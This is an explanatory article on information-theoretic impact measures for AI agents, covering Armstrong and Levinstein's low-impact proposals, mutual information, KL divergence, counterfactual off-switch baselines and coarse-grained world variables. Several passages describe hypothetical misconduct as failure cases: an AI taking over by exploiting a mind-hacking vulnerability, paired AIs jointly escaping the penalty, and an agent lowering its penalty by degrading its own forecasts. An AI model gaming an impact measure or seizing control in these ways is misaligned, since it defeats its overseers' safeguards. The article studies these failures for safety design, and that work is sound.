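# Measuring how much an agent matters by the information it gives an observer

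## What does it mean to measure an agent by the information it gives?

An impact measure is a number for how much an agent, usually an AI system, changes the world around it. Researchers in AI safety want such a number because many harmless-sounding goals become dangerous when the system pursuing them is powerful enough. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of a spam filter that stops spam by shutting down the internet. One remedy is to list everything the system must leave alone, but that list has to grow with the system's power. The other is to ask for a small effect overall, which requires a definition of "small". One family of definitions uses information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication, to measure the effect by how much someone's expectations about the world would change on learning that the agent was on, or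 what it did.

Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed this idea in blog posts in 2012 and 2013. *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) starts with agents that have a large impact. Someone playing the chess computer Deep Blue can predict very little about the game except that Deep Blue will win. If a superintelligent system is about to fill the universe with paperclips, its goal of making paperclips is the most important fact anyone has, and the name of the next US president hardly matters. Armstrong then reasoned that if an agent has little impact, its goals are a minor fact about the world, and a world without it would look much the same. Not knowing that the agent was on would make someone's predictions only slightly worse.

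These measures use predictions rather than a tally of physical differences because the tally is always enormous. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that anything an agent does or fails to do rearranges particles, and the rearrangement compounds over time. Predictions are much coarser, but every measure based on them needs an observer, meaning whoever holds the probabilities. The observer can be a person, an idealised reasoner or the agent's own prediction module. Two observers with different background knowledge can get different numbers for the same agent.

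### A lamp and a blackout

Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether an agent turns on. X is the event that it turns on, and not-X is the event that it stays off. A lamp on the casing lights exactly when the agent is on. The agent also affects the power grid in a way that raises the yearly chance of a national blackout from 1% to 2%.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks:

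H(A) = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

Base-2 logarithms give the answer in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The coin has an entropy of 1 bit. An observer who does not know how the coin fell puts the chance of a blackout this year at 1.5%. The entropy of "blackout or no blackout" is then 0.112 bits, which is low because an observer who expects no blackout will seldom be surprised.

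Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, write it as a difference of entropies, where H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

Mutual information is symmetric, so the lamp gives as much information about activation as activation gives about the lamp. An observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about activation before looking at the lamp and none afterwards, so the lamp carries 1 bit. For the grid, the uncertainty about a blackout starts at 0.1124 bits. It rises to 0.1414 bits (the entropy of a 2% chance) if the observer learns that the agent is on, and falls to 0.0808 bits if the observer learns that it is off. The average of those two is 0.1111 bits, so by symmetry the year's blackout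 record carries about 0.0012 bits about activation.

The lamp scores about 800 times higher than the grid, though the lamp harms nobody and the tampering causes one extra national blackout per century in expectation. Even an agent that is certain to black out the country within the year, where the chance would otherwise be 1%, gives only 0.96 bits, slightly less than the lamp. The formula doesn't include how harmful a blackout is, so every number would be the same if the event were rain on the village fête. Rarity lowers the score further, because mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, and rare events have little entropy.

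Mutual information is an average over everything that might happen. To say what one particular observation is worth, statisticians use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under another:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | X) / P(observation | not-X)

Alan Turing explained how to use this ratio in a wartime paper for codebreakers, *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (typeset edition, 2015). He called it the "factor". His rule, which is Bayes' theorem, was to multiply the odds on a theory before seeing the data by the factor to get the odds afterwards. In his example, one man in five dies of heart failure. Two thirds of those men die in their beds, compared with a quarter of men who die of other causes. Learning that a man died in his bed therefore gives a factor of 8/3, which changes the odds on heart failure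 from 1:4 to 2:3.

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Taking the logarithm lets us add the weights of independent pieces of evidence instead of multiplying their likelihood ratios. Turing measured weight in decibans, each of which multiplies the odds by 10^(1/10), or about 1.26. A man's dying in bed adds 4.3 decibans to the hypothesis that he died of heart failure. If his father also died of it, that adds 3.8 on Turing's invented statistics, and a ground-floor bedroom adds 10. The starting odds of 1:4 are equivalent to −6 decibans, so the total is 12.1, or odds of about 16:1 in favor of heart failure.

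In the running example, a blackout has a likelihood ratio of 2. This is a weight of 1 bit, or 3 decibans, in favour of the agent's being on, and it raises an observer's probability that the agent is on from 50% to 67%. A year without a blackout has a ratio of 0.98/0.99, a weight of about −0.015 bits, and barely changes that probability. A lit lamp has an infinite ratio, so an observer who sees one becomes certain that the agent is on.

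KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average weight of evidence between two distributions, taken over outcomes drawn from the first:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

Let P be the blackout probabilities with the agent on and Q those with it off. The divergence is 0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 0.0146, or about 0.0056 bits a year. Swapping P and Q gives 0.0045, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. Weights add over independent years, so an observer who starts from even odds and sees only the blackout record could expect to wait nearly 590 years for the odds that the agent is on to reach 10 to 1. By then the agent would have caused about six extra blackouts.

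An average like this hides how much the evidence varies from one observation to the next. In *Beyond the Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Samandar, Martin Barandiaran and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in cosmology, where researchers have used rules of thumb such as "a divergence of 1 nat is detectable". For two bell curves of equal width, 1 nat means that the centres lie about 1.4 standard deviations apart, so roughly one observation in four will still favour the wrong curve. Samandar and colleagues object that the divergence gives only the mean of the log likelihood ratio, whereas cosmologists have only one sky to observe and so get a single draw from the ratio's distribution. Anyone judging an agent by its effects on history likewise has only one history to observe. When the agent is tampering with the grid, 98 years in 100 still pass without a blackout, and each of those years is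 faint evidence that the agent is off, so all the evidence that it is on comes from the other two.

The lamp's KL divergence is infinite, because a lit lamp has probability zero when the agent is off. Whole worlds have a similar problem. A complete description of the world includes whether the agent is running, so a world that is likely given X is almost impossible given not-X. Armstrong set KL divergence aside for this reason in *The mathematics of reduced impact*. To compare futures, an observer must first group worlds that agree on a chosen list of variables, a step known as coarse-graining, and leave things like the lamp off the list.

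Mutual information stays finite here, but it depends on how likely activation is. Armstrong and Levinstein want activation to be almost certain, since people build systems to use them. In their set-up, the switch-on signal runs along a wire through a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. If the signal gets through 99.9% of the time, the lamp's score falls from 1 bit to 0.011 bits. An agent that had visibly conquered the planet would also score 0.011 bits, because there was so little uncertainty about activation to begin with. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities given X with the probabilities given not-X, which do not depend on how likely X was.

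### Information between which two things?

An agent's information score depends on which two things someone chooses to compare, and authors who use much the same mathematics have made very different choices.

| What is compared | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Activation and the future world | News that the agent is on changes predictions a great deal |
| Actions and later states | The agent could bring about many distinguishable outcomes |
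| Actions and goals | Someone watching could work out what the agent is after |
| Policy and environment | Someone who knew the best way to behave would know much about the surroundings |
| Trained and reference behaviour | Training has moved the agent far from a trusted way of behaving |

Armstrong's comparison of activation with the future world needs a baseline, a situation against which to compare the agent's effects. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the agent was never turned on. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents small test environments for safety problems, describes most existing approaches as using an "inaction" baseline, where the agent does nothing. The two baselines can differ, since people may react to a machine they know is running even if it sits idle. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest sealing the agent in a box, so that nobody outside can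 see whether it is active and any visible effect must come from its decisions.

The comparison of actions with later states is about what an agent could do. Salge and colleagues study empowerment, which is the greatest mutual information that an agent could create between its actions and its own later sensor readings:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the action, S′ is the later reading, and the maximum is taken over every way of choosing actions at random. An agent with four moves that reliably lead to four different readings has 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the moves lead to the same reading, three outcomes remain and empowerment falls to 1.58 bits. The number does not depend on what the agent actually does. Salge and colleagues use empowerment as a drive for artificial agents, which try to increase it when they have no particular task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*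 (2016), a survey of open research problems, considers penalizing influence instead, so that an agent would avoid even getting into positions where it could easily do damage.

When the measure is how much an agent's actions reveal about its goal, the observer is a second agent. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) trains an agent, Alice, who knows which goal earns reward in each round. Bob has to infer the goal by watching her. Alice is trained to maximize her expected reward plus β times the mutual information between her actions and her goal, given the state she is in. She learns to reveal her goal if β is positive and to hide it if β is negative. If the mutual information is zero, nobody can guess the goal from her actions at better than chance. If it is high, Bob may still fail to infer the goal because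 he lacks the computing power, so the mutual information is only an upper limit on what he can learn.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, look at information running the other way, from the environment into the agent. They take an environment with n states and m actions and assume complete ignorance about which action leads where. A policy picks one action for each state, so there are mⁿ policies. They prove that each policy is the best one in an equal share of the possible environments, for any reward that is not the same in every state. Learning which policy is best therefore cuts the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which is n log m bits. With three states and two actions there are eight policies, and the best one carries 3 bits about its environment. This measures how much of the world a successful agent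 must reflect, but not how much the agent changes the world.

The comparison of trained with reference behaviour is closely related to mutual information, although, unlike the other measures in this list, it measures a divergence between two policies and involves no second variable. Strouse and colleagues rewrite their mutual information as an average KL divergence between what Alice does when she has a particular goal and what she does on average over all goals, a "base policy" which they liken to habit. If we replace that average with a fixed policy that the developers trust, the same term measures how far training has moved a system from the trusted policy.

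A high score in one of these comparisons does not imply a high score in another. A burglar disguised as a plumber reveals little about his goal but still changes the contents of the house. So readers can judge whether a claim that an agent has "low information" is reassuring only if they know which pair of variables it refers to.

### Subtracting impact from a goal

Once there is a number for impact, the proposal for using it is short. Armstrong and Levinstein give the agent the objective

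U = u − μR

where u is the ordinary goal (paperclips made, spam caught), R is the impact penalty, and μ is the weight of the penalty. How to choose μ so that the agent still does something useful is a problem in itself.

They require u to be bounded, with a value near the maximum fairly easy to reach. The example in *The mathematics of reduced impact* is a paperclip maker whose u rises with each clip up to a thousand and then stays flat. Suppose that a thousand clips count as u = 1, and that the agent can always do nothing, for u = 0 and a penalty of zero. Any plan with μR above 1 is then worse than doing nothing, so the agent will never choose it. A reply in the comments under Armstrong's post uses this argument to answer a reader who feared that a huge penalty would drive the system to drastic measures. Without the bound, a plan that turns the planet into paperclips has an enormous R but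 also an enormous u, and if u grows faster than μR, the agent will choose that plan.

R, by contrast, is supposed to have no upper limit, and more impact should always bring a larger penalty. If R levelled off, an agent that had already reached the maximum could do any amount of further damage without further penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein state this requirement, but their first formula for R does not meet it. That formula takes the largest gap between the probability of a coarse-grained world given X and its probability given not-X, and a gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. With μ at one half, the total penalty could never exceed one half, so the paperclip maker would accept any upheaval that took it from no clips to a thousand. A penalty like this can deter the agent only if μ is larger than the whole range of u, and even then it does not distinguish between a disaster that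 reaches the maximum and a worse one.

The information measures also differ in whether they have an upper limit. Mutual information with activation cannot exceed the entropy of activation, which is 1 bit for the fair coin and close to zero for a system that was almost certain to come on. KL divergence is unbounded, but it can be infinite even for something as trivial as a lamp.

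## How different is the future with the agent on from the future with it off?

To measure how much an agent changes the future, an observer needs two forecasts, one for the world with the agent and one for a world without it. In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) split the task into choosing a default world, choosing a measure of the difference, and predicting what the agent's actions will do. Armstrong's proposals address all three parts, and they use a switch that can fail at random to define the default world.

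### A switch that can fail

Armstrong and Levinstein's noisy wire must have some chance of blocking the switch-on signal because the forecast for the world without the agent is a conditional probability, P(W and not-X) / P(not-X). If the wire never failed, P(not-X) would be zero and the forecast would be undefined.

*The mathematics of reduced impact* describes an earlier version with two AIs. A "master" gets a single action, which is to write the source code for a "disciple" that will act in the world. If X = 1, the code travels down the wire unchanged, and if X = 0, the noise erases it. For any code S, the master uses its evidence e to compute two distributions over future worlds, P(e,S,1) and P(e,S,0), and the penalty on S depends on how different they are. Because the master is running in both cases, the comparison excludes the effects of its own existence and measures only the disciple's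 effects. Armstrong acknowledged that the master would need to understand the world well enough to identify X as a physical event, but he thought this was much easier than solving the problems with other ways of defining a counterfactual.

Randomness also settles a question that Armstrong and Levinstein leave to a footnote. Their penalty uses ordinary conditional probability, so it compares what an observer would expect on learning that the agent was on with what the observer would expect on learning that it was off. They note that someone might care instead about what turning the agent on causes. Armstrong's post *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* explains the difference with causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The causal method sets X by hand and cuts every arrow leading into it. The evidential method sets X and cuts nothing, so X remains evidence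 about its own causes. Let c stand for the state of everything that might influence both X and the future W:

evidential: P(W | X) = Σ P(W | X, c) P(c | X)

causal: P(W | do(X)) = Σ P(W | X, c) P(c)

The formulas differ only in the last term, and they agree if learning X says nothing about c.

Comparing years with the agent on and years with it off can mislead if the operators' choice depends on the weather. Suppose that half of all years are stormy, and that the chance of a national blackout is 3% in a stormy year and 1% in a calm one. The operators turn the agent on in 90% of stormy years and 10% of calm ones, and the agent does nothing. The chance of a blackout is then 2.8% when the agent is on and 1.2% when it is off, so the comparison attributes the effect of the weather to the agent. Now suppose that the operators turn the agent on in 90% of calm years and 10% of stormy ones, and that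 the agent doubles the risk whenever it is on. The figures are then 2.4% with the agent on and 2.8% with it off, so a harmful agent looks protective. If the operators decide by flipping a fair coin instead, the figures are 4% and 2%, which correctly show that the agent doubles the risk.

The random step must come after any human decision. If not-X included the years in which nobody pressed the button, the operators' reasons for not pressing it would again be a common cause of the agent being off and of the outcomes. The noise must also be independent of the outcomes, so a wire that failed more often in thunderstorms would be unsuitable for this grid, which storms can also disrupt.

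The switch randomises only whether the agent is activated. A reader suspected that Armstrong's stochastic events amounted to causal decision theory, which chooses acts by what they would cause. Armstrong replied that he meant them for an event that could have turned out differently, not for counterfactuals about the agent's own decision.

### Keeping the off-world sensible

The forecast given not-X does not depend on how rare not-X is, but people's behaviour in that world might. *Humans get different counterfactuals* (Armstrong, 2015) describes two ways this could spoil the comparison. People could conclude from such an unlikely failure that all their models are wrong, and act erratically. Or they could feel embarrassed and turn the agent on anyway. The world given not-X would then contain the same agent a few minutes late, so the two forecasts would be similar, and even an agent that conquered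 the planet might get a low score.

His remedy is a switch with two stages. The signal first reaches stage Y, which lets it through 99% of the time, and then stage X, which blocks it with a tiny probability ε. People cannot tell which stage failed, but the agent still defines its baseline by X. When nothing comes on, people conclude that Y probably failed, with a probability of about 1 − 100ε. A one-in-a-hundred failure is common enough that it won't change anyone's view of the world much and that people will have planned for it, perhaps by committing not to try again. They would be only 91% sure that Y had failed if X fails one time in a thousand, as in the earlier example of a wire that works 99.9% of the time, and 99.99% sure if X fails one time in a million.

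Other machines can also make the baseline misleading. *Low impact*, an article on the Arbital website, credits Armstrong with noticing that this can happen when two AIs share a task and each would take over all of it if the other failed. Each calculates that the world would look almost the same without it, so each gets a low score even though together they have a very large effect.

The world without the agent is also not always a safe standard. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that if an AI is driving a car on a motorway, "doing nothing" probably means a crash. A baseline in which the AI was never turned on seems better, since a person would then still be driving. But Armstrong and Levinstein also want to hide from people whether the agent is active, so a driver who cannot tell that the signal failed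 will let go of the wheel while the AI is off, and nobody will be driving.

Evidence that fits badly with not-X creates a further difficulty. In *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, a juror has seen the accused man's gang tattoo and knows that everyone in the gang joined a brawl. The judge tells the juror to assume that the man was not there. A juror who reasons evidentially then has to explain the tattoo in some other way, perhaps by a mad tattooist who works on people in their sleep, and in that case the man may well be innocent. *Reduced impact AI* (2013) has the same problem. Armstrong wanted to compare worlds in which the agent's output wire had carried the same message, produced by random fluctuations in a gas when the agent was off. Daniel Dewey pointed out to him that an observer who saw a coherent message and knew that the signal had failed would not believe that the gas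 had produced it. It is more likely that something else, such as a cosmic ray, had turned the agent on. Armstrong therefore specified that the message in the off-world had come from the gas. This makes the off-world extremely improbable, but it ensures that the agent is off.

### Sorting futures into cells

Armstrong and Levinstein coarse-grain the futures by giving each world w a vector V_w, which lists the values of chosen variables, and putting worlds with the same vector into one cell. They suggest variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Armstrong's 2012 list included sewage volumes, ticket prices for travelling circuses and the pesticides used on strawberries.

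Few of these variables matter much in themselves. The idea is that no agent could gain great power without disturbing some of them, if the list is long and varied enough. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of variables, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the length of the list. With 270 yes-or-no variables, there are already more cells than atoms in the observable universe. They accept that an agent already in control of the world could set every variable to any value, so the list has to stop the agent before it gains that control.

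Nobody has to measure the variables, since the agent only has to forecast them, and their definitions can be imperfect. For example, "the Shanghai close" can be whatever signal a particular wire carries, which will be something else if the exchange no longer exists. The agent's own electricity use has to stay off the list, like the lamp, but the whole country's use may be noisy enough to hide the agent's.

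Some judgement about what people care about gets into the list, even if the designers hoped to avoid it. Naiff and Goel retell an argument against using large physical objects, which might seem a more natural choice than sewage and circuses. Suppose the AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If the measure is mass displaced, killing every human being is trivial by comparison.

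Armstrong and Levinstein then take the largest gap in any one cell:

R = max over w of | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not-X) |

*The mathematics of reduced impact* had instead added up the gaps over all cells, as an integral:

R = ∫ | P(e,S,1)(W) − P(e,S,0)(W) | dW

These measures behave very differently as the list of variables grows. Suppose an agent is certain to black out the country this year, and the chance without it would be 1%. If "blackout or no blackout" is the only variable, the largest gap is 0.99 and the sum of the gaps is 1.98. If we add ten variables that have nothing to do with the agent, each as random as a coin flip, every cell splits into 1,024 equal parts. The largest gap falls to 0.99/1,024, or about 0.001, while the sum is still 1.98.

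With the maximum, irrelevant variables dilute the penalty. If the list had billions of variables, an agent would get a large penalty for forcing the world into a few particular cells, but almost none for causing a diffuse and messy catastrophe. This is the opposite of what Armstrong and Levinstein wanted from a long list. They say that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work, and the sum is a natural candidate because splitting a cell can never lower it. Half the sum is also the largest gap in probability for any event that the variables can describe, however many cells the event covers.

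The sum cannot exceed 2, which it reaches when the two forecasts have no cell in common. If the cells are so fine that each one reveals whether the agent was on, every agent scores 2, including one that sits still. *Low impact* describes this as a general failure of impact measures. If every action already has the maximum penalty, the penalty no longer affects which action the agent chooses. The article adds that the failure may appear late, because an AI with a crude model of the world might behave well in training and later realise that everything it does affects everything else.

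### Divergences that stay finite

KL divergence is infinite for complete worlds, as it was for the lamp. It is infinite in both directions because each forecast gives zero probability to every world that the other allows.

Coarse-graining often removes the infinity, but not always. For the agent that is certain to cause a blackout, the divergence of the on-forecast from the off-forecast is 6.64 bits. The divergence of the off-forecast from the on-forecast is infinite, because a year without a blackout is possible with the agent off but impossible with it on.

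Armstrong and Levinstein suggest looking at bounded Bregman divergences. A Bregman divergence starts from a function F that curves upwards everywhere:

D_F(P, Q) = F(P) − F(Q) − ∇F(Q)·(P − Q)

This is the height of F at P above the flat surface that touches F at Q. If F is Σ p log p, the result is KL divergence again. If F is Σ p², the result is Σ (p − q)², which is never more than 2. Armstrong and Levinstein do not pick a particular F and leave open whether any will work.

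The squared version shows why it might not. Two forecasts over complete worlds have no world in common, so the formula reduces to Σ p² + Σ q². This sum depends on how concentrated each forecast is, not on how the worlds in one differ from those in the other. On coarse-grained worlds, squaring brings back the dilution. Adding ten irrelevant coin flips to the list lowers the score for the certain blackout from 1.96 to 0.0019.

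*The mathematics of reduced impact* considers two comparisons that don't match up worlds. One looks only at the shape of each forecast, such as its variance, its highest probability or the number of its peaks. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that an agent might produce a forecast of the right shape for a world that it had thoroughly optimised. For example, raising the chance of a blackout from 1% to 99% swaps the probabilities of the two outcomes but leaves the shape unchanged. The other comparison measures how long a description of the on-forecast must be for someone who already has the off-forecast. Armstrong saw a problem with this too, since the shortest description may be just the AI's source code plus the fact that X = 1, whatever the AI goes on to do. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013) he wrote that he had more hope for comparing the information in activation with the information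 in other evidence.

### The ceiling on mutual information

Mutual information between activation and the future is always finite, because it cannot exceed H(X), the entropy of activation. That ceiling is 1 bit at even odds and 0.011 bits if activation has a probability of 0.999. Writing mutual information in terms of KL divergence shows where the ceiling comes from and what has happened to the infinity. Let p be the probability of activation, and let M be the forecast of an observer who doesn't know whether the agent is on, so that M = p P(W|X) + (1 − p) P(W|not-X). Then

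I(X;W) = p D(P(W|X) ‖ M) + (1 − p) D(P(W|not-X) ‖ M)

The expression compares each forecast with the mixture M rather than with the other forecast. Because M gives the on-forecast weight p, no world can be more than 1/p times as likely under the on-forecast as under M, so the first divergence is at most log(1/p). Likewise, the second is at most log(1/(1 − p)). The weighted average of these two limits is H(X). At p = 1/2 the expression is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard bounded and symmetric variant of KL divergence.

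For the certain blackout at even odds, the probability of a blackout under M is 50.5%. The divergence from M is 0.986 bits for the on-forecast and 0.933 bits for the off-forecast, which average to the 0.96 bits given earlier. This is less than the lamp's full bit because a blackout might have happened anyway, so seeing one is slightly less reliable evidence that the agent is on.

| Case | Largest gap | Sum of gaps | Sum of squared gaps | KL divergence of on from off (bits) | Mutual information at even odds (bits) |
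|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 1 | 2 | 2 | infinite | 1 |
| Blackout risk rises from 1% to 2% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0056 | 0.0012 |
| Blackout certain | 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 6.64 | 0.96 |
| Blackout certain, ten coin flips added | 0.001 | 1.98 | 0.0019 | 6.64 | 0.96 |

The lamp scores higher than the certain blackout in every column, and only leaving the lamp off the list of variables changes that. The ceiling also leaves little difference between the scores of very harmful agents. If an agent destroyed every city in the country, and this would never have happened without it, it would score 1 bit, only 0.04 more than the agent that caused a single blackout. If activation has a probability of 0.999, the two scores are 0.0114 and 0.0112. A designer could multiply the score by a large μ, but this would multiply the lamp's penalty by the same factor.

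### Only predictable differences count

We wouldn't call an agent powerful just because it caused a large effect. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a very close election. On polling day the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They think this should count as low impact, because many minor things could have changed the result of such a close election. Their rule counts only differences that someone could predict in advance from knowing X.

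Suppose that Alice's chance of winning is 50% with the agent off. If the agent doesn't know how apricots affect this voter, its forecast with itself on is also 50%, and it incurs no penalty for the breakfast. If it knows that apricots will win Alice the election, its forecast is close to 100%, and the gap of about one half makes the penalty large. Armstrong and Levinstein consider the agent's limited foresight helpful because it separates small inadvertent effects from large deliberate ones.

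Armstrong insists that the agent estimate the probability of a world with X = 1 and its probability with X = 0 before subtracting one from the other. In his example, a hurricane would strike one place with the agent on and another with it off, and the agent has no clue where. Suppose it will strike one of 1,000 equal stretches of coast. Each stretch has a probability of 0.1% in both forecasts, so every gap is zero. If the agent estimated the gap directly instead, it would know that the storm will almost certainly land on different stretches in the two worlds. Its expected sum of gaps would then be 1.998 out of a possible 2, and almost anything it did would carry that penalty.

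Some later formulas subtract first and then take the average. Naiff and Goel agree that only predictable effects should count, but one measure they offer is the expected size of the largest gap between the features of the actual world and those of the baseline world. If a feature is a fair coin flip in both worlds, and the two flips are independent, the expected gap is one half even for an agent that changes nothing. Lindner and colleagues discuss penalties on the distance between one state and another. They find that in chaotic surroundings, a high weight on the penalty makes the agent do nothing, while a weight low enough to let it act may also allow real damage.

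How much chaos the rule excuses is a matter of dispute. In the comments under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, one reader argued that a chaotic system with many random inputs settles into a stable spread of outcomes, which the AI's small disturbances don't alter. A critic replied with an AI that truthfully answers "yes" to a question. Seeing the answer makes someone sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. Both can be right. The sneeze leaves the forecasts alone if the agent cannot trace its consequences, but a single chain of events that the agent can trace is enough to separate them. (What the agent might then do to cancel out the difference is a separate problem.)

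A better forecaster can trace more of these chains, so it will get a higher score for the same harmless act. Lindner and colleagues expect highly capable agents to be the most reluctant to act for this reason. They advise against weakening the agent's foresight, because it needs foresight to avoid side effects. The problem has some limit, because no amount of intelligence makes chaos predictable. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of the weather more than ten days ahead. It also notes that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, and an agent that did this on purpose would make a difference it could predict.

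*Low impact* objects that the rule measures changes in beliefs about the world rather than changes in the world itself, and asks whether an agent may release poison so long as it doesn't know who will get hurt. This objection can be answered if the agent knows that it is releasing poison. Suppose the poison will kill 1,000 people in a country of 50 million. Each person's chance of dying rises by only 0.002 percentage points, but the forecast for total deaths rises by 1,000, so the agent gets a large penalty if total deaths are on the list of variables. The objection is much stronger when the agent doesn't know that the substance is poisonous, because its two forecasts are then the same and its penalty is zero however many people die.

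This also means an agent could lower its score by becoming a worse forecaster. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the agent calculates R with its own probability module, and ask what would happen if it modified that module. One answer is that an agent committed to low impact would make sure its future versions had low impact too, but Armstrong and Levinstein did not find this fully reassuring.

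## How important is the news that the agent is on, compared with other news?

The gap between the forecasts with the agent on and off measures how much X, the news that the agent is on, changes what people expect. It doesn't measure how X compares with other news that changes expectations, such as an election result or a cold winter. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong therefore suggested comparing X with the rest of what an observer knows, which he called the evidence e.

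X can't be compared with raw evidence, because the result depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who has watched twenty trillion cat videos learns almost nothing from the next one, so X would look important beside it even if the agent did very little. But someone who knows nothing about the world can't draw conclusions from X. Armstrong considered two ways around this problem.

### Absolute and relative importance

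Absolute importance measures whether X tells an observer more than other facts do. Armstrong suggested compressing e to remove repetition, then penalising the agent if knowing X matters more than knowing a typical bit of the compressed e.

Compression makes every bit look equally informative, even when the news differs in importance. In a perfectly compressed file, each bit is like a fair coin flip, independent of the others. If the chance of a national blackout is 1% a year, the blackout record contains about 0.08 bits a year, so twelve years of it fill roughly one bit of the file. The coin toss at a village cricket match also fills one bit, so it has about the same entropy as twelve years of a country's blackout record.

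Measuring how far each fact moves the forecast does not show which fact is more important if the forecast is detailed enough. Armstrong compares the name of the next US president with the name of the plant in his back garden. A different plant would disturb the particles around it differently, and the disturbance would spread, changing the positions of atoms in the sun within eight minutes. To an observer who tracks every particle, changing either fact changes the whole future, even though the president seems more important.

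The president matters more than the plant only to observers who discard detail. Armstrong gives the example of two gases in equal compartments, separated by a partition that someone is about to remove. The average pressure is worth remembering, but once an observer knows it, the two separate pressures don't help predict the pressure after the partition is removed. He hoped that an AI's limits would force it to discard information in this way, and so determine which facts count as important. But the ranking would then depend on the AI's abilities, and the plant would matter more to an AI that could follow more detail.

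X has relative importance if it changes which other facts matter, and measuring this does not require compression. Suppose a very complicated combination of lights and sounds could hack the human mind. If no AI comes on this year, the name of the next president is more important than this vulnerability. If a superintelligent AI comes on and wants to take over, the vulnerability is more important, because the AI can exploit it and nobody will live to see the election. Armstrong's penalty would be the total size of these changes in importance. He thought it would be very hard to evade, since an AI would have to take over using only facts that were going to matter anyway, and in the right amounts.

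The power grid shows a weakness. Suppose that, without the agent, the chance of a blackout is 1.5% in a severe winter and 0.5% in a mild one, so the weather makes a difference of one percentage point. The control software may also have a flaw, but nobody exploits it, so it makes no difference. Now consider three agents:

- One exploits the flaw, which adds two points to the risk if the flaw exists. The importance of the flaw rises from zero to two points, and the agent gets a penalty.
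- One adds a single point to the risk in every winter, whatever the software. The weather and the flaw matter exactly as much as before, so the penalty is zero. If half of all systems have the flaw, this agent causes as many blackouts as the first.
- One is certain to cause a blackout. The weather no longer matters, which is a change of one point, so this agent gets a smaller penalty than the first.

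Relative importance detects agents that depend on unusual facts. It can miss an agent that does the same harm whatever the facts are.

### Expected utility over many goals

Armstrong and Levinstein later gave a formula that measures importance by what somebody might care about:

R = max over u′ and S of | E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, not-X) |

Here u′ is a utility function, which scores how good each possible world is by some standard, and E is the expected score. The designers choose a large set of these functions. S is any selection from a list of background facts that are compatible with both X and not-X. The penalty is the largest difference that X makes to expected utility, across all functions in the set and all choices of S.

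Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI, or some other superintelligence, could choose functions that probably cover what people want or might want, with others added as a precaution. They introduce the formula by saying that X should not stand out among a large number of facts. But the formula measures only the effect of X, so a designer who wanted to compare X with other facts would also have to work out the effect of a typical fact.

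Suppose u′ is 1 for a year without a blackout and 0 for a year with one. With no background facts, the agent that raises the risk from 1% to 2% scores 0.01, the agent that is certain to cause a blackout scores 0.99, and the lamp scores zero. This measure gives the ranking that entropy and divergence did not, but the ranking depends on three choices.

The first is how to scale the utilities. Multiplying a utility function by 1,000 leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but multiplies its contribution to R by 1,000. Because the formula takes a maximum, a function written in large enough units will determine the penalty by itself. Armstrong and Levinstein give no rule for this. One remedy is to rescale each function so that the worst possible world scores 0 and the best scores 1. But if the set contains every function on that scale, R (with no background facts) is half the sum of the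 gaps between the two forecasts. The function that produces this result gives 1 to every outcome that X makes more likely and 0 to all the others. A change in the probability of a blackout then counts no more than an equal change in the probability of rain on the village fête. The formula can reflect how much each outcome matters only if the designers leave some functions out or give them less weight.

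The second choice is which functions to leave out. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude any that depend directly on X. A function that depends on the lamp must be left out too, because it gives a gap of 1 even for an agent that does nothing except light the lamp. Yet some people care whether the machine is running, perhaps because they object to it on principle or own shares in the company. Excluding their preferences conflicts with the aim of covering everything that people may care about.

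The third choice is the list of background facts, S, which can undo the rule that only predictable differences count. The capricious voter's apricots didn't change the forecasts of an observer who didn't know how he would react to them. But S may include the facts that the election is otherwise tied, that he will vote for Alice after apricots, and that he will vote for Bob after the biscuits he would have eaten without the agent. Given those facts, the agent changes Alice's chance of winning from 0% to 100%. Since the formula uses the background that gives the largest penalty, the agent receives the full penalty for an effect it could not foresee.

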